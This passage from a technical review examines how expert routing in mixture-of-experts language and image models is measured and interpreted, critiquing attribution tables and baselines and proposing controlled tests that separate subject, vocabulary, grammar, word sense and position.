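| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
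| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

The Jaccard overlap between the top experts of different domains averaged about 0.87 in all three models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a committee even though its developers had already added two shared experts, which bypass the router, to handle common tasks.

The shares are less striking given the committees' size. If six active experts divided the weight equally, any four that the router always selected would carry 67% of it. The four-member committee with the highest share in DeepSeek-V2-Lite carried 70.5%. With eight active experts, five would carry 62.5%, and the largest committee in Qwen3 carried 67.0%. These committees therefore carry only slightly more than an equal share, and the main finding is that the router selects the same experts in every domain.

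Using the last token may explain part of this. If all the prompts ended in the same words, such as "Answer:", their last tokens would have similar hidden states whatever the subject. In the last layer of OLMoE, Wang, Xu and colleagues found a committee with 44% of the weight, but Raman and colleagues, who used several kinds of prompt, found little overlap. OLMoE's developers also found that the experts were used fairly evenly across all the tokens of ordinary web text, so few, if any, could have run on nearly every token.

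Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web texts in ten languages and again found small committees, so the exam format cannot fully explain them. But in six of the 14 layers they list, the committee for web texts shares no experts with the committee for exam questions, so in those layers the committee is stable across school subjects but not across kinds of text.

They also suppressed the committee in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% for the three layers they highlight. They acknowledge that they did not suppress other experts for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the committee.

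A model can have shared experts and still route subjects differently. Zhou and colleagues used half of their documents to find the experts that contain more than their share of a subject's important neurons. In the other half, the combined share of selections going to these experts was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for that subject than for others, depending on the model. Because they chose the experts and measured the routing on different documents, this is better evidence than a difference within a single sample.

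### The tables for Mixtral and OLMoE

Two tables from 2024 suggest opposite answers to whether experts specialise by topic. For one, Jiang and colleagues ran parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources, through Mixtral and counted how often each expert was selected in the first, middle and last layers. The distributions for physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar in all three layers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution.

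*OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports the opposite for the model's experts. For each domain, it gives the percentage of tokens for which each expert is among the eight selected, which would be 12.5% if the router used all experts equally. Many experts were far above or below this level in particular domains, and one expert in the first layer ran on nearly every token of the arXiv papers. The paper measured Mixtral the same way and found that every expert stayed close to its even share of 25%.

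At least part of the contrast therefore comes from the models rather than the way of counting, perhaps because of how Mixtral's developers created its experts. The number of experts also limits what a table can show. An expert can receive at most four times its even share when two of eight experts are active, and at most eight times when eight of 64 are active.

Both tables support claims about how the models route the tested texts, but their only baseline is even use of the experts. An expert that runs on 40% of the tokens in every domain is far above that baseline without favouring any domain. The expert's own average across domains would be a fairer baseline. Neither paper compares its table with shuffled labels, resamples documents or repeats the training with another seed. This matters less for Mixtral, because these checks mainly guard against seeing differences that aren't there. For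 OLMoE, the largest differences are probably too big to be noise, but the smaller ones could come from a few unusual documents.

*RouterInterp* repeats the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with a better baseline. It divides a source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens, so an expert that every source uses equally scores 1. Across about ten million tokens from 16 sources, most scores were near or below 1, but a few experts had strong peaks for sources such as arXiv or GitHub. In the worked table, the same ratio ranges from 0.29 for code in expert 1 to 2 for code in experts 3 and 4. Scores near 1 are evidence against experts reserved for one source, but they don't rule out moderate preferences like those in the table.

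### A gate for radio signals

This kind of table can look very different when the same design is trained on two datasets. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that identifies how a radio signal encodes information. Its four experts receive the same signal at different time resolutions. The gate also receives the signal and uses a softmax to give every expert some weight.

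On a dataset with 1.2 million signals of ten types, the gate separated digital from analogue signals. One expert had the highest weights for digital types, and another for analogue types such as ordinary FM radio. On a similar dataset with 220,000 signals, the weights were nearly uniform except for one type of AM signal, for which one expert had a weight of 0.593. This is the only type missing from the larger dataset.

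Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that the gate learned to distinguish digital from analogue signals by itself. The first table supports the claim that the gate routes them differently, but the model had trained on labels for all ten signal types, so it had already learned to tell them apart. The two tables also describe different experts, because each dataset required separate training and the most accurate versions used different sets of time resolutions.

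Neither table has repeated runs, shuffled labels or error estimates. A second seed would show whether the uniform weights are typical of the smaller dataset or an accident of one run. The dataset with the clearer table also did not gain more from having multiple experts. Compared with a single expert, the best four-expert version gained 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on the larger dataset, where the gate separated the signals, and 2.0 points on the smaller one, where it hardly did. However, other choices of four time resolutions gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the smaller dataset, so much of the 2.0 points could be luck.

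## Finding out which property of the input the router follows

A difference between two rows can pass every statistical check and still have little to do with subject. Legal and medical texts also differ in their words, grammar, length and layout, and a router could separate them by any of these. To find out which one it uses, we have to change one property of the text and keep the others the same.

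### Words

The simplest alternative to grouping by meaning is that the router may follow vocabulary. *OpenMoE* (2024) presents a language model with 32 experts per layer and plots its routing for many kinds of text. The plots, mostly from a single layer, show little difference between subjects or between programming languages, but more between natural languages. The router tended to send simplified and traditional Chinese to the same two experts, and Japanese and Korean to another.

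Routing was most strongly skewed toward particular experts at the level of individual tokens. The router sent the token "ed" to the same few experts whichever word it ended, and one expert's most common tokens included "have", "has" and "had". The paper concluded that the router follows a token's identity and not its context.

Such a router can appear to follow subjects. The router favoured expert 21 for most code and mathematics, and also sent it many equals signs and line breaks. Suppose an expert receives 60% of these symbols and 5% of all other tokens. If the symbols make up 30% of code and 5% of novels, the expert receives 21.5% of the code but 7.8% of the novels, although the router treats each token the same way in both.

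We can calculate this effect for a whole attribution table. We first average each token type's routing over a mixed collection of texts, then predict each category's row from how often that category uses each token type. Any difference between the predicted and actual rows needs another explanation. This works only for tokens that are common in every category, because the average for a word like "plaintiff" would come almost entirely from legal texts.

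Zhou and colleagues applied a similar restriction when they compared the most important neurons inside the experts, keeping only the 6 to 11 token types that occurred in all 18 of their text sets. This raised the overlap between different domains in OLMoE from 24% to 48%, so vocabulary explains part of the original difference. But samples from the same domain still overlapped by 86%. Across six models, 74% to 91% of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences inside the experts rather than from routing, and the shared tokens may still have been more frequent in some domains than in others.

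Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) measured only the routing, layer by layer, in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses eight of 256 experts per token, wrote 851 programs from one prompt. Programs counted as equivalent if they compiled to the same low-level instructions. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the experts used at matching points in two programs. Random selection would give 0.016.

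| Layer (of 0–39) | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.83 means that two tokens share about seven of their eight experts, and 0.22 means that they share about three. Token identity matters in every layer, but most in the first. In the middle layers, occurrences of the same token in different programs share fewer experts than in the first layer, and different tokens share more, as we would expect if the surrounding text had more influence there.

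Hayashi and colleagues also compared 20 pairs of programs that began identically and then diverged. The overlap for identical tokens fell from 0.58 just after the split to 0.29 after 200 steps. All the programs sort an array in C, so their contexts differ much less than a contract and a medical record do. The effect of context could be larger in more varied text.

Comparisons of routing need to hold constant the token the model reads as well as the one it writes. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compares the routing just before a Qwen model writes the marker that ends its turn, across ten mathematics problems. The routes clustered by problem, with less than 5% mixing, so the output token doesn't determine the routing. But each route comes from the step where the model processes the token before the marker, and that token may differ between problems.

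### Grammar

A router that groups "have" with "has" may be following grammar rather than individual words. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and labelled each token with its word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. In each layer, they picked the k experts that handled each part of speech most, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. They calculated the share of that part of speech that these experts handled.

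They also trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the experts it used in all layers.

| Model | Experts used per token | Share with even routing | Actual share | Accuracy of predicted part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 25.0% | 51.9% | 86% |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 25.0% | 50.2% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 48.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 43.6% | 80% |
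| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 6.7% | 38.9% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 48.8% | 75% |

The routing clearly contains information about grammar, but this could be a by-product of information about words. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time, which beats every model in the table. The same word could also appear in both the training and test data, so the network could have learned which routes belong to which words. The most concentrated routing was in one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, where two experts handled 85% of the punctuation. This fits either explanation, because punctuation has very few distinct tokens.

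The experiment could separate grammar from word identity by testing the network on words absent from its training data, or by comparing uses of words with two grammatical roles, such as "record" in "the record" and "they record". If routing follows grammar, two noun uses of "record" should share more experts than a noun use and a verb use.

*The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. These specialties are broader than single words but narrower than subjects.

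### Word senses

Words with several meanings allow a more direct test, because the token stays the same while its meaning changes. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They asked each model to define the word in context and started its answer with a sentence that ended in the word.

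They then counted the experts that the two sentences shared in each layer and corrected for chance:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

If a model selects k of N experts, two random selections share k²/N experts on average. This is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256, and 0.5 for Mixtral, which selects two of eight. Two selections that share half their experts therefore score 0.48 in DeepSeek-R1 but 0.33 in Mixtral.

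In all three models tested, pairs with the same sense shared more experts than pairs with different senses. The gap was largest in the middle layers. The t statistics below measure the gap relative to its sampling error. We can convert these statistics into more intuitive effect sizes if the pairs were split equally between the two conditions and the scores were roughly normally distributed.

| Model | t statistic | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that a same-sense pair scores higher than a different-sense pair |
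|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1 | 0.77 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11.1 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.82 | 0.49 | 64% |

The last column would be 50% if there were no effect. The effect is moderate, and the scores for the two kinds of pair overlap considerably. Olson and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to meaning increases with model size, but they acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 also has many more experts and different training. Its scores average over more selections per layer, which could reduce noise and enlarge the standardised gap.

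The experiment rules out spelling as the cause, but not the surrounding words. Two sentences about a river bank are more likely to share words such as "water" than a sentence about a river bank and one about a savings bank.

The published version, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), adds an experiment that avoids this problem. Olson and colleagues kept the sentence fixed and replaced the target word with a word of similar or dissimilar meaning. Expert overlap again differed significantly between the conditions. Neighbouring words cannot explain this result, but frequency or grammar might, since words with similar meanings may also be alike in those respects. The two experiments have different weaknesses, so together they are stronger evidence of routing by meaning than either is alone.

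These results contradict the strict version of the claim in *OpenMoE*, because the sense of a word would make no difference if only token identity mattered. DeepSeek-R1 is the more important counterexample, because *OpenMoE* had already reported Mixtral as an exception. But token identity can still have a large effect when sense has a moderate one, and Hayashi and colleagues found both influences in one model.

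Olson and colleagues also argue that DeepSeek-R1's experts specialise in styles of reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into separate features, to find groups of related tokens while the model solved a simulated laboratory task. One feature was active on "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which mostly used the same few experts. This evidence is much weaker, because experts 81 and 89 are among the top five for "hypothesis" and "approach" but also for "floor" and "walls". The router may simply choose them often in that layer.

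### Position

The *OpenMoE* plots also show that tokens at neighbouring positions in a text tend to go to similar experts. The router may be responding to the words rather than to position itself, because titles and introductions contain different words from later paragraphs. We can separate the effects of wording and position by placing the same sentence after short and long passages of unrelated text.

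Two effects can also look like a preference for certain positions. OpenMoE limits how many tokens each expert may process, so in multilingual text and instructions, later tokens often skipped the experts. The first token of a text can have a hidden state very unlike the rest, so excluding that token is safer.

### Why similar routing does not mean similar inputs

All these properties can affect routing only through the hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick use this to explain what shared experts can reveal. Since the scores are s = P·h, those of two tokens a and b differ by P·(h_a − h_b). The size of this difference has an upper limit:

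‖P·h_a − P·h_b‖ ≤ ‖P‖·‖h_a − h_b‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router matrix can stretch a vector. If two hidden states are nearly the same, the right-hand side is small, so their scores must be similar. If they are far apart, the bound is large and allows the scores to be either similar or very different.

In a hypothetical model, the hidden state has three numbers and the router uses the first two as the scores of its two experts:

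| Token | Hidden state | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2.0, 1.0, 0) | (2.0, 1.0) |
| b | (2.1, 1.0, 0) | (2.1, 1.0) |
| c | (2.0, 1.0, 50) | (2.0, 1.0) |

Tokens a and b have similar hidden states and similar scores. Token c's hidden state is very different from a's, but c gets exactly the same scores because the router gives the third number no weight. Two categories can therefore share experts even when the model represents them very differently.

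Wang and colleagues' first proposition tightens the limit by using the fact that hidden states vary mainly along certain directions. Let Π project a vector onto the r directions with the most variation. Then

‖P·h_a − P·h_b‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖·‖Π(h_a − h_b)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h_a − h_b)‖

The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the hidden states vary little along them. It can still affect which experts the router selects. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Lower-ranked selections are therefore a less reliable guide to the main differences between inputs.

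In their abstract, they call similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The proposition supports only sufficiency, and their measurements include many pairs with different hidden states and similar scores. They found the same pattern when they compared whole passages of web text and mathematics. Passages from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states, which would explain why tables often separate broad subjects.

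*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) calculates exactly which part of the hidden state can affect the scores. This visible part lies in the directions that the router matrix uses. The rest, called the blind part, still reaches the experts but has no effect on that layer's routing. In the example above, the visible part is the first two numbers and the blind part is the third. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden state has 2,880 dimensions, but the visible part has at most 32 because each router has 32 experts.

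In six models, information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the blind part. The visible part contained more of it in the first and last layers than in the middle layers, which fits the pattern in the programming experiment. However, the comparison between the two parts favours the blind part, which is many times larger. A fairer baseline would be a random part of the hidden state with as many dimensions as the visible part.

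Ye, Yuan and Sharkey also traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in times of day passed through three visibly different sequences of experts. The router's choice of experts therefore depends on more than the current token. However, a colon in a time always follows a digit, so the preceding token could explain some of the difference.

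### Tests on problems, prompts and answers

Subject can also be a poor guide to routing in longer texts. Wang and colleagues ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the load.

Solutions to the same problem by different authors (here, language models) shared about 60% of these experts. Solutions to different problems by the same author shared about as many, and repeated solutions to the same problem by the same author shared many more. The author's way of writing therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the choice of problem does. But every text was a solution to a competition problem, so the test doesn't show whether routing separates mathematics from other subjects.

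A second test followed the routing from prompt to answer in Ling-mini, a model tuned to follow instructions. Each pair of prompts asked for different concepts in the same style, the same concept in plain and mathematical language, or solutions in different languages. The model used its experts in nearly the same way while reading the two prompts in a pair. Once it started writing, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others. A table made from prompts alone can therefore miss differences that appear in the answers.

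The most extreme case was gpt-oss-20b, whose late layers used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon. The routing for the two diverged as the model answered the question.

To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 of 32 experts in each late layer that were used most on a single handwritten paragraph. With the last two layers reduced this way, the loss on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when they included the answers, so the removed experts still mattered for writing them.

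They suggest that late layers prepare the output, and gpt-oss-20b tends to begin its answers similarly whatever the question. Removing the chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking) made the routing of unrelated inputs less similar, which supports this explanation. ERNIE-4.5, which has no comparable reasoning format, did not show the same effect.

Repetition can also make routing more similar. In models that normally sent unrelated texts to different experts, repeating each text up to 12 times shifted the texts towards the same experts. Repeating passages is therefore a poor way to pad shorter texts when an investigation needs texts of equal length.

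### How training can hide or create a difference

Falke and colleagues' experiments showed that balancing the load over too little text can hide a category. This could happen because the router stops using a feature that separates the categories. Suppose one such feature of the hidden state is +1 in legal text and −1 in recipes. The router adds 0.2 times this feature to expert 1's score and subtracts the same amount from expert 2's. Legal tokens then have routing weights of 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, and recipe tokens have the reverse.

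In a batch with equal amounts of legal text and recipes, each expert has half the total weight and there is no penalty. In a batch of only legal text, expert 1 has 60% of the weight. The penalty then pushes the router to give the feature the same coefficient for both experts, which spreads legal tokens evenly across them. A batch of only recipes has the same effect. The model can still represent the difference between law and cooking, but its router no longer uses it.

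Wang and colleagues' second proposition generalises this. They write each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to the whole batch and ξ varies from token to token with an average of zero. For small scores, the average routing weights over a batch are approximately

1/E + (P·μ − m)/E

where E is the number of experts and m is the average entry of P·μ. The weights are even only if all entries of P·μ are equal, so that the common part adds the same amount to every score. The proof considers a router trained only to balance its load. In a real model, which also has to predict text, the effect should be weaker.

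Measurements on trained models are consistent with the proposition but do not isolate the cause. The routers in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a balancing penalty, gave less weight to the direction that hidden states shared. The routers in Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, which balanced their load without a penalty, did not. But these two models also used a different training algorithm, and in Trinity-Mini the hidden states did not become more alike in deeper layers, so its router had less to suppress.

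Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demons in the Detail* that models balanced over small batches lost their specialisation and used the same experts for different topics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the proposition could explain this finding. Small batches contain less variety, so the whole batch is more likely to share a topic.

The experts' starting point may also affect routing. *OpenMoE* suggests that Mixtral lacked strong token preferences because its developers probably created its experts by copying parts of an existing model that had no experts, which could have left them similar. Wang and colleagues say this probably also explains Mixtral's weak specialisation by subject.

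Neither paper tests this explanation. Copying evidently doesn't prevent all specialisation, since Mixtral's routing predicted parts of speech with 84% accuracy and differed between word senses. A proper test would train two models on the same data, one with copied experts and one with random starting values. Someone with only a finished model can't run this test, but should check how the developers created the experts before interpreting similar rows.

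Routing can also depend on how well the model knows a category. According to *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, models don't send text in languages they don't understand, such as Bambara, to the same experts as text in their main languages.

### A test with matched texts

Anyone who can run an open model can separate many of these influences by testing short sentences. For example, to find out whether legal and medical contexts change the routing of an ordinary word, we can start with "The judge read the report" and record the experts used for "report". In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so any change of context has to come before the word.

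Each change needs a control that alters the text in a similar way but leaves the property of interest the same:

| Property | Changed text | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The doctor read the report | The lawyer read the report |
| Grammar | The judge will now report | The judge has one report |
| Position | The starting sentence after 400 tokens of unrelated text | The starting sentence after a different 20 tokens |
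| Word | The judge read the letter | The starting sentence unchanged |

Every text except the long one in the position test begins with the same neutral 20-token introduction, which keeps the sentence away from the unusual first token.

The test for subject has six steps:

1. Choose ten legal and ten medical nouns for people, such as "judge" and "nurse". Each should be a single token, and the two groups should be about equally common in ordinary text.
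2. Write about 50 sentences that make sense with all 20 nouns and end in the same few ordinary words.
3. Run every combination through the model and record the experts used for the last word in each layer.
4. For each sentence, count the shared experts for every pair of nouns. Subtract the average for pairs from different subjects from the average for pairs from the same subject.
5. Shuffle the legal and medical labels among the nouns and repeat the calculation a thousand times.
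6. Repeat the test with and without the chat template.

The shuffle has to move whole nouns, just as resampling has to draw whole documents. Twenty nouns can be divided into two groups of ten in 92,378 ways, which is more than enough for the test.

For example, suppose the model uses eight experts per token. In a middle layer, two uses of "report" share 6.8 experts on average when they come from the same subject and 5.9 when they come from different subjects, so the effect of subject is 0.9 experts. If replacing "report" with "letter" leaves only 3.1 shared experts, the word has a much larger effect, but the subject still matters. In the first layer, the effect of subject might be close to zero.

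A positive result could still come from a direct association between "judge" and "report" that has little to do with law in general. One can check this by moving the noun to an earlier sentence, as in "Anna is a judge. She read the report", and seeing whether the difference remains. The next check is to replace "judge" with a description without legal vocabulary, such as "Anna decides who goes to prison".

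## Comparing the routing with what the experts compute

If an image model sends most photographs of deer to one expert, that expert might respond to deer, to fur or to the grass in the background. The routing weights could be the same in all three cases, so we have to look at the expert's output.

### Running every input through every expert

Experts are separate sub-networks, so we can bypass the gate and run the same inputs through each of them, including inputs that the gate would send elsewhere. This gives one output vector for every combination of input and expert. We can then examine the vectors in several ways:

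- Rank the inputs by the length of the output vector, ‖fᵢ(x)‖. Neuroscientists call the inputs at the top of such a ranking the most exciting inputs.
- Train a simple classifier to tell two categories apart from the expert's outputs. Its accuracy shows how well the expert separates them.
- Measure the distance between the outputs for every pair of inputs. Inputs that the expert represents in a similar way are close together.

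Distances also let us compare experts from different training runs, whose output coordinates have no common meaning. Here are hypothetical distances for three photographs:

| Pair | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cat and truck | 4.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Dog and truck | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Experts 1 and 2 put the pairs in the same order, so their distances have a rank correlation of 1, although expert 2's outputs are larger. Expert 3 reverses the order, which gives a rank correlation of −1 with both. It places the dog near the truck, perhaps because both photographs have the same background.

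These methods can give different answers about the same experts. Suppose one expert outputs 1 for the dog, 2 for the cat and 3 for the truck, and another outputs the same numbers minus 4, which are −3, −2 and −1. By absolute value, the truck excites the first expert most and the dog excites the second most, but the distances between the outputs are the same for both experts. Two experts can therefore have different most exciting inputs and still contain the same information.

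### Image experts that respond to texture

In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) used all these methods on image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts. They trained ten models of each size, with different seeds, on 100,000 unlabelled photographs. Training pushed each model to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one photograph, such as a cropped version and a recoloured one, and different outputs for different photographs. Each image passes through three shared blocks of layers before the gate picks two experts for it.

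They first read the routing in the usual way, using 8,000 test photographs from ten classes. Most experts received either mainly photographs of animate things or mainly photographs of inanimate things. The photographs with an expert's highest gate scores often came from a single class, so someone who looked only at the gate might conclude that the model has experts for birds, planes and trucks.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs then ran every photograph through every expert. One expert appeared to specialize in deer. But when they repeated the test with 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most to many kinds of grainy, finely textured images. The deer photographs had shared this texture, and the ten-class test set was too narrow to show whether the expert was responding to the texture or the animal.

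*Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes a similar effect in how drawings were routed. Some cat drawings that looked like faces went to the expert for faces, regardless of their label.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs described the experts more systematically with 66 dimensions derived from about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. They used these dimensions, which include "animal-related", "metallic" and "fine-grained pattern", to predict each expert's gate score and the length of its output vector. The table gives the strongest dimensions for a four-expert model.

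| Expert | Gate score | Variance explained | Output length | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Furnishings, electronics, metallic | 48% | Electronics, black, transport | 14% |
| 2 | Animals, powdery or earthy, food | 53% | Fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals | 13% |
| 3 | Furnishings, transport, electronics | 54% | Transport, long or thin, electronics | 20% |
| 4 | Animals, food, body parts | 42% | Animals, body parts, flying or sky | 14% |

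The human dimensions explain 42–54% of the variance in gate scores but only 13–20% of the variance in output length. In the sixteen-expert model, the ranges for the two measures overlap, but the average is still higher for gate scores.

The table supports a milder conclusion than Tangtartharakul and Storrs's claim that routing alone "systematically mischaracterises" what experts encode. For experts 1, 3 and 4, the gate and the output indicate broadly the same kinds of object. Only expert 2 changes, from animals in the gate to fine patterns in the output, where animals are still the third-strongest dimension.

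The low percentages for output length also have several possible explanations. Human judgements about objects may miss image properties such as contrast. The regression allowed only positive coefficients, so it could not directly describe an expert that responds less to a property. And a vector's length leaves out some of what the vector contains, as the example with the subtracted 4 shows.

When we run every image through every expert, the images that activate an expert most strongly may include some that the gate never sends to it, and training did not shape its response to those. An expert may respond most strongly to grain, yet process only animals when the model is in use because the gate sends it nothing else. We should therefore make a second ranking of only the images the gate sends to each expert.

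### What the image experts have in common

Tangtartharakul and Storrs next trained classifiers to distinguish every pair of the ten classes using the outputs of each expert in one four-expert model. For all four experts, the classifiers separated animate from inanimate classes well, and classes within each group less well. The pattern was very similar across experts, even though their most exciting inputs differed. It also held for 27 broader object categories.

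An expert that receives mostly vehicles can thus still tell a dog from a horse. This weakens any claim that one expert holds the model's knowledge of animals and another its knowledge of vehicles. Part of the similarity may come from the three shared blocks, which process every image before the experts do. Training the same classifiers on the output of these blocks would show how much the experts add.

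To find out which patterns recur across seeds, Tangtartharakul and Storrs took 1,854 photographs, one for each kind of object, and measured the distance between each expert's outputs for every pair of photographs, about 1.7 million distances per expert. For each model size, they correlated these distances between all pairs of experts from the ten models, then clustered the experts by similarity. Two clusters fitted best at every size. Experts in one cluster responded most to animate, organic and irregularly textured things, and those in the other to artificial things with regular shapes.

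The result supports a coarse reading of these models, since the same division appears in the routing and the outputs and recurs across seeds. The split in two also appeared with 8 and 16 experts, where the gate does not always choose the same pair, which suggests that it is not forced by the use of two experts per image.

It is less certain that the division is between animals and artificial objects. Animals tend to have irregular textures and artificial objects tend to have straight edges, so the experts could be responding to texture and shape instead. Photographs of smooth animals and furry toys would help distinguish these explanations. The search also considered only 2 to 15 clusters, so it could not have shown that the experts vary gradually without forming groups.

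### One domain or several unrelated ones

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde tested whether the tokens that an expert in a language model receives have anything in common. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each hidden state by adding up a few features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning because they are active only on certain tokens, such as the names of electronic components.

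The study compared two hypotheses. The domain hypothesis is that an expert handles one coherent field, such as medicine, so its features should be related, for example anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures. The superposed hypothesis is that an expert handles several narrow, largely unrelated topics.

The test had four steps:

1. For each token, calculate an expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat to be selected.
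2. Estimate how much each active feature adds to the margin. Look for features that add more on tokens the expert receives than on other tokens, and keep the top 20 for each expert.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, and sort the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.
4. Count how many clusters each expert's 20 features fall into.

The count would be 1 if every expert had one domain, and would average 50·(1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 if the features fell at random into 50 equally large clusters. In the deepest layer tested, it averaged 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for the superposed hypothesis, but note that the experts retain some thematic coherence.

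The count is far from 1, but 1 is a very strict prediction. With 50 clusters covering all subjects, a purely medical expert could easily have features in three or four of them. The method also assigned each feature to only one expert, which could split up sets of related features.

The random baseline is uncertain as well, because real clusters differ in size. If five clusters held 60% of the features and the other 45 shared the rest equally, random assignment would give about 12, close to the observed averages. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a better baseline. The experiment makes it unlikely that each expert has a single narrow domain, but we can't tell from it how far the grouping of features by expert departs from random.

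According to its automatic description, one expert in the middle of gpt-oss-20b responds to a mixture of inputs: words for injuries such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

The routing also depends on many features at once. Lasy and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the selected experts from the active features. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the classifier finds. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 was 0.28 with one active feature per token and 0.79 with 128.

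### Sharing an expert without being alike

An expert can handle two unrelated topics by using different neurons for them. Suppose neuron 1 is active on recipes and adds the vector w₁ to the output, and neuron 2 is active on code and adds w₂. If a₁ and a₂ are the neurons' activations, the expert's output is

f(x) = a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂

A recipe gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, and code gives the reverse. Both go to the same expert, which outputs w₁ for the recipe and w₂ for the code. The expert applies a separate rule to each, although a reader of an attribution table might conclude that the model treats them alike.

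Lasy and colleagues give a reason why training might favour such combinations. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, since the expert seldom has to process both at once. Related topics, such as diseases and medicines, often occur together and would interfere more. If this is right, two categories may share an expert because they rarely occur together rather than because they are similar.

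Their second reason is that balancing the load over small batches splits each subject among many experts, so each expert gets pieces of many subjects. This argument is weaker for OLMoE, which was trained on batches of about four million tokens, unless the training program balanced the load separately on each processor.

The cluster counts do not directly support the interference argument. If training kept related topics apart, an expert's features should be more scattered than random ones, but by the published baseline they are less scattered. A direct test would count how often two features are active on the same token, and compare pairs that favour the same expert with pairs that favour different experts.

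Whatever the cause, a shared expert is weak evidence for a rule claim in a language model. Similar rows across many experts and layers are less likely to be a coincidence, but the experts could still be processing the two categories with different neurons in every layer.

### Experts as narrow specialists

Herbst, Wermter and Lee are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They argue that one sentence is enough to describe an expert's narrow task. They first tested neurons inside the experts on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and kinds of code. Detecting a concept often took only one neuron in mixture-of-experts models, but usually took several in ordinary models.

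For each concept, the evaluation used the best expert in the best layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to contain a good neuron. The mixture-of-experts advantage was still large when related models were compared. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than an ordinary model that uses seven billion.

To label an expert, Herbst and colleagues looked for the passages where it changes the hidden state most. The size of that change depends on both the expert's gate weight and the size of its output, so they ranked passages by the product of the two, gᵢ(x)·‖fᵢ(x)‖.

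A language model read the top 20 passages for each expert and the words the expert's output made more likely, then wrote a one-sentence label. Another model used the label to identify passages where the expert was active. Most labels reached an F1 above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE continued chemical terms after endings such as "-amine", another handled patents and legal citations, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the administrative geography of Iran.

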